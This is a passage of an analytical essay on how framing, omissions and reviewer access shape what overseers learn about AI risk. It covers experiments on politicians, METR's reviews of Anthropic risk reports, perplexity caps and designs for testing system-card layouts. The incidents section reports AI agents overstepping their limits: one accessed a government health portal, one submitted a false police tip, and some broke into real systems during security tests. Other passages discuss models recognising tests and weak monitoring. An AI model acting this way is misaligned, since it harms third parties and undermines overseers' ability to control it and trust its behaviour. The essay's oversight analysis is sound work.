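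The invitations also varied in emphasis, which made them a test of emphasis framing in a real setting. Some stressed near-term benefits, such as help with the recovery from COVID, and others stressed secure jobs in the coming decades. The emphasis made almost no difference to whether people clicked: the long-term version reduced clicking by 1.5 points, about what one would expect from chance.

Some American and British invitations included local polling on climate policy. The polling did not increase interest on average, but it made American politicians respond more to their voters. Among those who saw it, each extra five points of local support for regulating emissions went with a rise of about ten points in the chance of clicking, compared with politicians who did not see it. British politicians showed no such pattern.

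Nineteen days after the invitation, and five days after the seminar, the organisers sent everyone a link to a climate pledge. A trusted sender can get a politician to look at information, but neither the choice of sender nor the emphasis on short-term benefits had a detectable effect on who clicked on the link. Clicking a link in an unexpected email is a much smaller step than passing a law, and the researchers could not check which towns went on to make a commitment.

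### More evidence and more accountability

Politicians may also misread figures because they dislike the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied this in 954 Danish politicians in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. They showed the politicians figures on how well two suppliers ran a public service and asked which had performed better. Only one answer was correct, which makes this a better test of judgement than the childcare study. Suppose a councillor believes that private firms run services better. If the councillor makes more mistakes when the better supplier is public than when the same figures show a private firm doing better, the belief is interfering with how the councillor reads the figures.

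The politicians tended to reject figures that contradicted their attitudes. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that the results were largely the same for ordinary voters. The politicians' experience with public services and their statistics therefore did not seem to reduce this tendency or make it much worse.

In one experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied how much information the politicians got while keeping the two suppliers' relative performance the same. They expected more evidence to help, but it made the politicians rely more heavily on their existing attitudes. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two members of the team, Dahlmann and Petersen, still think that evidence changes attitudes eventually, because few politicians can deny unambiguous facts for long without losing credibility. Their experiments measured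 only the immediate response.

This finding counts against making system cards longer. The Danish figures had one right answer, whereas a 200-page card usually contains both reassuring and worrying results. A reader who has already decided that a model is safe or dangerous will find something in it to support that view.

Making politicians answer for their judgements is one possible remedy, but the results are mixed. In Sheffer and colleagues' loan problem, some politicians read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Of these politicians, 81% voted to continue, compared with 86% of the others. In the choice between economic plans, 65% of politicians kept the current policy when accountability was greater, compared with 70% when it was not. Both differences suggest slightly less attachment to existing policies, but neither was statistically significant.

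In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States, and the wording changed their choices too. Reminding them that the public would judge the decision made them more willing to gamble, but only if they planned to run again. This doesn't show that accountability made them less sensitive to the wording.

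The most discouraging result is that politicians relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information when they had to justify their assessments (Christensen and Moynihan, 2024, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*). An earlier conference version, Christensen's *Justification Requirements as a Debiasing Measure Against Motivated Interpretations of Factual Information?*, found that expecting to give reasons made both citizens and politicians put more effort into the task. The extra effort seemed to reduce the influence of attitudes among citizens and increase it among politicians, though Christensen called the results mixed. A likely explanation is that politicians are used to defending positions, so when asked for reasons they look for arguments on their own side.

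Accountability might work better on civil servants than on politicians. Politicians answer to voters who often share their views, while an agency's analyst may have to show a manager, an auditor or a court that the figures support the conclusion. These experiments were on politicians, so they can't settle whether that kind of accountability helps.

### What differs for AI overseers

None of these experiments used AI safety evidence. In most of them, politicians answered a questionnaire about an imaginary choice and had no chance to ask questions. AI overseers can often ask for more information. For example, a regulator who reads that a model is "98.8% safe" can ask the developer how many requests failed and how the previous model did. In the disease problem, each participant saw only one wording, and asking how many people would die under the programme that saves 200 would have revealed the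 other.

Working in a team should also reduce the effect of wording. Suppose each member of a four-person team has a 30% chance of converting a success rate into a failure rate. If they read independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). The benefit shrinks if all four rely on the same executive summary, or if the one who notices doesn't speak up. Teams help less with motivated reasoning, because colleagues who share an attitude are likely to misread the same figures in the same direction.

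Overseers also benefit from hearing rival accounts. A legislative committee can hear from the developer, a competitor and a critic, each with a reason to mention what the others leave out. But the climate invitations suggest that some politicians will pay less attention to an account because of who sent it. An outside evaluator's name might therefore make a safety finding more persuasive to one legislator and less so to another.

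Legislators may have weaker opinions about AI models than about childcare, on which many had already taken a position. If so, presentation could matter more for AI than it did in the American studies, and existing attitudes less. That would change if the parties took opposing sides on AI safety, as they have on climate in the United States.

Training may matter more in a technical agency than in a parliament, though even the compliance experts in Bogucka and colleagues' study benefited less from a long report than from a short card. The study didn't test whether the experts were easier or harder to mislead than the public.

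The Danish politicians had all the figures they needed to work out which supplier had done better, so the ones who got it wrong could have found their mistake by looking again. AI overseers often can't check a developer's failure rate this way, because rerunning the test takes access to the model, computing power and specialist staff. They can remove the effect of the wording by asking for the result in a different form, but they still won't know whether the developer chose a hard enough test or reported all of its results.

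## Cases in which reviewers saw more than the published report

Developers have let a few outside reviewers see material withheld from the public. These reviewers can compare it with the published version and say publicly whether the missing parts changed their minds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this for Anthropic at least five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The argument of the August risk report

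Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers its models up to 15 July. In it, the company rated the risk from misaligned models "low" but conceded that the evidence could still plausibly support its earlier rating of "very low".

Anthropic set out the case in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing. The next three are about motive. Anthropic expected little harm from known misbehaviour or from hidden flaws that appear only in particular situations, and it thought a hidden flaw affecting everything a model does was very unlikely. Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards, which Anthropic thought likely to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had such a pervasive flaw. The last two are that the list of dangers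 is complete enough and that the risk from deliberate tampering is low.

In the third claim, Anthropic called a pervasive hidden flaw "very unlikely" on the strength of four supporting claims, two of which use the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion could be justified if the four claims are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces of evidence of that strength give odds of 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25, or a probability of about 2%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do in use, the combined probability may be not much lower than 20%. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

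### Which of METR's beliefs moved

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up.

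The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but their overall verdict still matched Anthropic's.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model has bad goals, times the chance that it could act on them, times the chance that monitoring fails to stop it. With invented values of 10%, 1% and 10%, the result is one in 10,000. A reviewer who learns that monitoring would fail half the time would raise this to one in 2,000. If "low" means anything under one in 500, both estimates are low. But if the next model is ten times as likely to be able to act, a reader who trusts the monitoring gets one in 1,000, which is still low, while the reviewer gets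 one in 200, which is not.

An overseer who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic therefore misses the most useful point, that the agreement may not hold as models improve. An outside scorecard that gives a point for publishing a risk report would also leave this out. At least one digest, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included both the agreement and the reservations in its heading for the passage on the review, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

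Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it, but did neither. It commented on the draft, and METR made minor wording changes in response but kept its conclusions.

This is one team's account of its own opinion. Nobody gave a similar team only the public version, so the case can't show how much of METR's doubt came from the withheld examples and how much from its staff's experience. The closest comparison is Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which comments on the public version without special access. One of its headings concerns AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, which he traces to section 5.2.5. A patient reader could therefore have found one reason to doubt the monitoring, though well after the chapter containing Anthropic's main argument about misalignment. METR had further reasons that were not in the public version.

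### The other reviews

METR's reviews differ in how much its staff saw and in what the extra material did to their opinion:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public version | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal critique, samples of test data, written answers and interviews | The risk was low and the redactions were reasonable |
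| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages and answers to over two dozen questions | The model's awareness of tests may weaken the alignment assessment |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Other unpublished material | The risk was very low, but the report's evidence didn't establish it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to mid-July | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, and the monitoring was weaker than it looked |
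| November 2026 | The same models automating research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In the first case, the hidden material was mildly reassuring, so readers can't assume that a redaction hides bad news. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found that only two sets of redactions mattered to its assessment. These concerned how much more computation Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. After seeing them, METR agreed that the report's conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

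That review also changed the report it examined. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine and three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. These changes improved the report but slightly mislead its readers, who see less disagreement than there was. METR later partly remedied this by publishing two reviews of each report it examined in spring 2026, one of the text it first received and one of the revised text. It did this for its March review (METR, 2026), for which it had seen the five redacted passages, and again in May.

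METR's May review is the clearest case of further evidence changing a reviewer's conclusion. METR (2026) wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, which suggested that the model could not do research unaided in key fields. None of this depended on confidential information. METR objected to evidence that Anthropic had published, above all a survey about how people inside the company used the model. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

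In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Capability thresholds are supposed to trigger action, so this disagreement could matter more in practice than one about the overall risk label.

### How far readers can rely on a reviewer

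Five reviews broadly accept a company's account, or at least don't overturn it, but this support may be weaker than it looks because all five come from the same organisation and concern the same company. In October 2026 that company, Anthropic, could have stopped publication altogether. METR's assurance that Anthropic cut nothing from the review resolves the concern about the October text, but it doesn't show whether a much harsher review would have been published.

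In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", citing METR's small staff, its social ties to people at AI companies, the office building it shares with some of them, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw its access at any time. He was responding to a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges pointed out that financial auditors with ties this close would have to step aside.

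If he is right, METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems, but its criticisms are more credible, because a reviewer with friends at the company has little reason to call the company's report "far from adequate" unless it thinks so.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should depend less on reviewers' judgement. She wrote that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could distinguish competent evaluators from friendly ones. She said a careful reader's interpretation of an earlier METR investigation would be about as good as her own.

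Six weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which falls well short of this ideal. The reviewers could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason and arguably a safety reason. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would help with such evidence, but the public can't provide one without seeing it.

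### Which number overseers should watch

Even reviewers who see everything have to decide what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the whole industry should use a single measure, how well models predict text, to compare models and set shared safety standards.

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text by giving a probability to every possible fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

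OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%. That gain looks modest given how much more the models can do. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

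Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and promise not to pass each one until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits of this kind on 30 November. The measure is attractive because OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, whereas most tests of ability stop being useful within a year or two, and because a developer can take it before the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Pachocki also accepted a drawback of publishing the figures, which is that competitors can see where OpenAI stands.

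In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied for the company. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but thought loss a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model gets rewards for good results and learns, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. His example is two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan also argued that developers could game the loss measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

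OpenAI's published figures support his first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although they are almost three years apart. An official who had watched only this number from 2023 to late 2025 would have thought progress at OpenAI had nearly stopped, and would then have seen a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

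In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It might achieve less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap doesn't cover. Ivanov also described a way to game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is.

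Choosing between these measures is like choosing a map projection. Mercator keeps compass bearings right and Equal Earth keeps areas right, but no flat map can do both. A graph of loss accurately shows how well a model predicts but not what later training adds, so GPT-4o and o1 appear at the same height. A capability index separates them, but it depends on which tests its makers include. Someone forecasting the next model may want the loss graph, while a regulator deciding what safeguards a finished model needs will usually want the capability index.

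Another problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, and Kaplan warned that the results are not comparable. They are like maps of two countries drawn in different units, with neither map stating its units. A trend within one company is still informative, but a comparison such as "Anthropic is at 0.8 and OpenAI at 0.9" would not be.

The comparison with maps fails once the measure becomes a limit, because companies will then train their models to stay under it. Publishing both loss and a capability index would correct a misleading picture with little effort, but it would do much less to prevent this kind of training.

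### Incidents that authorities learned of late

None of these refinements help an official who doesn't know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching the cost of Australian health care got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. Albanese criticised the delay, as quoted in the headline of Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

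The public waited another two weeks, until 24 September, but OpenAI wasn't responsible for that part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and text messages that showed delays and worries in Canberra as well.

Once the story was out, Albanese called the incident a hack, while OpenAI wrote of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that the portal exists to give statistics to anyone who asks. Albanese also said that the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this in its account, and investigators were still examining it. The two descriptions are an ordinary case of emphasis framing, and readers could compare them within a day, though they had seen neither during the previous three months.

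The second, smaller case began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Between those dates, Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Its August risk report covered the period up to 15 July, three days before the tip.

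Neither incident seems to have done much direct harm. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The cases are therefore not evidence that earlier notice would have prevented anything, but officials could not begin to investigate until someone told them. A regulator can easily restate "98.8% safe" as "1.2% unsafe", but cannot reinterpret an event that nobody has reported.

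Harley's silences needn't be deliberate, and a company may report an incident late because it didn't know about it earlier. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January, that Anthropic hadn't known about when it made the first disclosure. Preparing files for an outside reviewer exposed the gap, and finding such gaps may be a better reason for outside reviews than the conclusions reviewers reach.

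The same incidents also led to a dispute about emphasis. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Critics objected, and the company later backed away from the letter. Its September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. The misconfiguration was also a cause, so the letter had emphasised one true cause over another. Critics could object to that emphasis because Anthropic had already published the facts.

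For incidents, leaving them out probably matters more than how they are laid out, because an omission affects expert and hurried readers alike and gives critics nothing to examine. This is less clear for risk reports. The withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring in October, but in May the worst faults were in a survey that anyone could read about.

These cases are also a biased sample, since they exclude any incident that no company has noticed or admitted. Anthropic has made a partial check for incidents it had missed. After finding the fourth break-in, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer inspection. It found nothing else as serious, though it used its own model, Claude, for the closer inspection.

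## How the effect on overseers could be measured

None of the experiments described so far gave officials a real system card in more than one layout. A study that did so could mostly use methods researchers have already developed for other subjects. It would also need a standard to compare readers' beliefs with, and enough overseers willing to take part.

### The framing effect and the error

Suppose that one group of readers gets a card's results in layout 1 and another gets them in layout 2. Everyone then states the probability that the model will contribute to serious harm within a year. If the average answers are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and both layouts carry the same information, then

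framing effect = *m*₁ − *m*₂.

The error of a layout compares its readers with a panel that has full access to the model and the developer's records, a more complete version of what Anthropic gave METR. If the panel's average answer is *p*, then

error of layout 1 = *m*₁ − *p*.

Subtracting one layout's error from the other's removes *p* and leaves the framing effect. The framing effect therefore measures how far apart the two groups of readers are, but not which group is closer to the panel. Two invented cards show why this matters:

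| | Readers of layout 1 | Readers of layout 2 | Panel | Framing effect | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card A | 11% | 3% | 12% | 8 points | −1 and −9 points |
| Card B | 3% | 3% | 12% | None | −9 and −9 points |

With card A, the framing effect is large, but layout 1 has a small error because its readers end up close to the panel's view. Georgia's map of infection rates did something similar. A developer that preferred layout 2 could still cite the eight points as proof that layout 1 alarms people. With card B, the developer could truthfully say that layout made no difference, even though both groups are far too confident. Both groups could be overconfident because both layouts left out the same bad result.

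The panel can also be wrong, and its members will disagree. If nine experts' answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is 4 points (12/√9), so the study couldn't distinguish a three-point layout error from no error. When probabilities are small, one high answer can also distort the average. If nine readers say 0.1% and one says 20%, the mean is about 2%, a figure none of them gave, so researchers should report the median as well.

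### Omissions, layout and readers' mistakes

Some of a layout's error comes from information missing from the card, because the full-access panel knows things that no version of the card contains. To isolate this part, a second panel could read only the published card, with no time limit. If the full-access panel says 12%, the second panel 8% and ordinary readers 3%, then four of the nine points of error come from what the developer left out and five from how people read the rest.

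Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, make a similar split for charts by calculating how well a perfectly rational reader would do with each one. In their example, people decide whether to salt a car park overnight. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't. The forecast low is always 5 °C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 16%. A chart that shows only the forecast low looks the same every night, so even a perfectly rational reader can do no better than never salting, which loses 7.96 points a night on average. With a chart that also shows the uncertainty, the same reader salts on the riskier nights and loses only 5.69. The 2.27-point difference is due to the information missing from the first chart. If real people lose more than the rational reader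 would with the same chart, the extra loss is due to how they read or use it.

Researchers often blame readers for poor decisions without checking whether they had enough information to make good ones. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI predictions. In only ten did at least one version of the task give participants enough information for a rational person to work out the best choice.

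Researchers can easily forget to tell participants how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless delay. Without that information, two officials can read a card equally well and still choose differently. In the car park example, salting is worthwhile once the chance of frost exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. A regulator who considers a wrong approval ten times as bad as a needless delay should also delay a model at about 9% risk, but one who considers it a hundred times as bad should do so at about 1%. Participants also need a definition of serious harm and some idea of how often earlier models caused it.

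### Keeping the information the same

Only equivalence framing keeps the information strictly constant, as Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar point out. But Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. She sees good reason to study them, because politicians and journalists rarely limit themselves to rewording a single figure. AI developers rarely limit themselves to this either.

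A study of system cards could present the same facts in several layouts, changing only their order, headings and wording. Hurried readers would still see different facts in each layout. To measure how much this matters, researchers could require half of the participants to read every page and let the others read what they like. If an unfavourable result on page 106 changes beliefs only among people who had to read that far, the remedy is to move it forward, since rewording it would do little good.

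Even equivalent wordings can carry different information. Brugman gives the example of a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, which suggests that the speaker does too. An overseer who reads "98.8% safe" may likewise conclude that the developer considers the result good. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things. Researchers could test whether overseers make this kind of inference by telling some participants that a computer chose the wording at random. If the effect vanished in that group, the other participants probably read the wording as a clue to the developer's opinion.

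### A study with real system cards

The material could come from the published cards of about six models, with the companies' names removed so that their reputations don't affect the answers. The set should include some models that worry the panel and some that don't. If participants judged only one model, someone who always answered "5%" might look well informed without having read anything.

One layout would keep the developer's order and wording, including success rates and phrases such as "slightly lower". Another would start with the unfavourable results and give them as failures per thousand requests. A third could open with a table that compares the new model with its predecessor and puts each caveat next to the result it qualifies. All three would include the predecessor's figures.

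After reading the card, participants would estimate the probability of serious harm, then choose to approve the model, delay it or ask for more information. Anyone who asks for more should have to write down what they want to know. Finally, participants would pick the card's real caveats from a list that also contains false ones, so that someone who ticks every box doesn't get a perfect recall score.

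Paying for accuracy would give participants a reason to read carefully, but the payment has to reward honest answers. One suitable payment is 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect to earn the most by saying 30%. This works for events that researchers can check within months, such as whether the developer will raise its own risk rating in its next card, but it is of little use for catastrophes. The extra pay for reading carefully also has to be large enough to matter. With the pay scheme that Wu and colleagues imagine for the car park, a perfect reader would earn 94.3 cents per decision after studying the chart and 92 cents without looking at it.

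The closest published model is a study of US federal employees, *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a government research team. The team contacted 1,469 people who work with evidence or decide on funding, and 191 of them, from 22 agencies, took part in 2021. They read about invented government programmes and stated the most they would pay for each. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of result they achieved. Participants judged programmes in three formats, shown in random order: on their own, beside an alternative, and with the yearly cost per person affected.

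*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) measured how much officials' valuations of a programme rose when its impact doubled. In the plain presentation, they rose by only 33%. Showing two programmes side by side added 26 percentage points to that increase, and providing a cost calculation added 20. The general public's valuations rose by 21% in the plain presentation, and the two aids added about as much for the public as for the officials.

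A study of system cards should use the same measure, because it shows whether judgements change when the facts do. Researchers could vary a model's failure rate and see how much risk estimates change under each layout. An average estimate can't show this, because a layout that led everyone to say 12% regardless of the results would look perfect for card A. But doubling the failure rate doesn't necessarily double the chance of serious harm, so the panel would still have to decide how much beliefs should change.

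The researchers should publish their plan before collecting any answers, as Bell and Toma (2021) did. If a study has twelve independent outcomes and layout affects none of them, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). A plan that names one main outcome prevents the researchers from later choosing whichever outcome gave the strongest result.

Researchers should also question overseers again after a week or two, since many official decisions come long after the first reading. Coppock (2017) found in 18 experiments that effects were about half as large after ten days, and that the effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing. If the same is true of model cards and dashboards, an order of presentation that makes readers miss a fact may do more lasting harm than a flattering adjective.

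Follow-ups require many more participants, though. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an earlier experiment in which a frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half of the participants had come back, and the later figure was not significantly different from zero or from 0.71. Detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many people, and if half of them drop out, the study has to recruit eight times as many.

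### How many readers it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Under the normal approximation, these choices contribute the constant (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, to every calculation. For a yes-or-no answer, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

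An experiment would need about 514 readers in each group to detect a gap as large as the one between Georgia's two maps, 53.2% against 44.5%. An agency with 50 staff could put only 25 in each group, which is enough to detect a gap of about 40 points, such as 70% of one group approving a model and 30% of the other. A null result from that agency would be almost no evidence against framing effects of ordinary size.

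A study needs fewer people if they answer on a scale. To detect a shift of *d* standard deviations, separate groups need 2 × 7.85/*d*² people each. If everyone reads both layouts, the study needs 2 × 7.85 × (1 − *ρ*)/*d*² people in all, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two answers. Some people are more worried about AI than others whatever they read, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation.

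The last column of this table assumes that 13% of those invited take part, as in the federal study:

| Design | Effect to detect | People needed | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, yes-or-no answer | 53.2% against 44.5% | 1,028 | 7,900 |
| Separate groups, answer on a scale | 0.5 standard deviations | 126 | 970 |
| Both layouts, correlation 0.6 | 0.5 standard deviations | 26 | 200 |
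| Both layouts, correlation 0.27 | 0.5 standard deviations | 46 | 350 |
| Both layouts, correlation 0.27, effect a fifth smaller | 0.4 standard deviations | 72 | 550 |

The correlation of 0.6 is probably optimistic. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 30 outcomes from published studies in which people judged two versions of something, and found a typical correlation of about 0.27. At that correlation, the number of readers needed rises from 26 to 46. The last row allows for the shrinkage that often occurs when people answer twice.

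Recruitment is the bigger obstacle. At a 13% response rate, an agency of 50 would supply six or seven people. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), who analysed response rates in 342 surveys of political elites, note that such populations are small by definition. Several agencies would have to pool their staff, and their directors would have to make participation part of the job. But busy politicians have taken part in at least one similar study. In *How Research Affects Policy*, leaders of Brazilian municipalities estimated how well an early childhood programme would work in their area, then saw research findings and changed their beliefs.

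### When everyone reads both layouts

Reading one layout can affect how people respond to the next, which researchers call carry-over. Participants may remember their first answer and want to seem consistent, or guess what the study is about. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured this effect by running six well-known experiments on 13,163 Americans, who answered some questions once and others twice. Asking twice made the effects about 20% smaller on average but roughly halved the standard errors, as quadrupling the sample would.

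Asking the same people twice is usually more accurate than comparing separate groups. Suppose the true effect is *E* and separate groups would measure it with a standard error of *s*, giving an expected squared error of *s*². If asking the same number of people twice biases the estimate by 20% of *E* but halves the standard error, the expected squared error is (0.2*E*)² + (0.5*s*)². Asking twice is therefore more accurate unless *E* is more than about 4.3 times *s*, and no small agency could run a study that precise.

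System cards pose a worse problem than survey questions, because a reader who learns about a flaw from a clear layout can't unlearn it before reading an unclear one. Researchers should therefore choose at random who starts with which layout. This invented example shows the average stated risk when layout 1 adds ten points to a starting belief of 20%, and four of those points stay with people who read it first:

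| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Layout 1, then layout 2 | 30% | 24% |
| Layout 2, then layout 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Layout 1 minus layout 2 | 10 points | 6 points |

Averaging the two rounds gives eight points, which is too low. Liu and Zhang show that the average is off by half the difference in carry-over between the two orders. If both orders had left people four points more worried in the second round, the average would have been right. Randomizing the order therefore solves the problem only when carry-over is equal in both directions, but clear layouts probably teach people more than unclear ones.

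A better remedy is to use a different model's results in each round, so that participants carry over reading habits but not facts. However, answers about two different models will correlate less, so the study will need more people. The first round alone is also a valid experiment comparing separate groups, so researchers can still use its results if the second round goes wrong.

Liu and Zhang advise against using a test for carry-over to decide whether to use the second round, because the test is too weak. In their main example, with 453 participants, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but a carry-over difference had to be at least 0.34 points to be detected reliably. They recommend reporting how large a carry-over difference would make the result insignificant. As a share of the measured effect, this is 2(1 − 1.96/*t*), where *t* is the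 effect divided by its standard error. A study with 80% power typically produces a *t* of about 2.8, so a carry-over difference of 60% of the effect would make its result insignificant. In the eight papers Liu and Zhang checked, the difference averaged 35%.

### Which questions people think of asking

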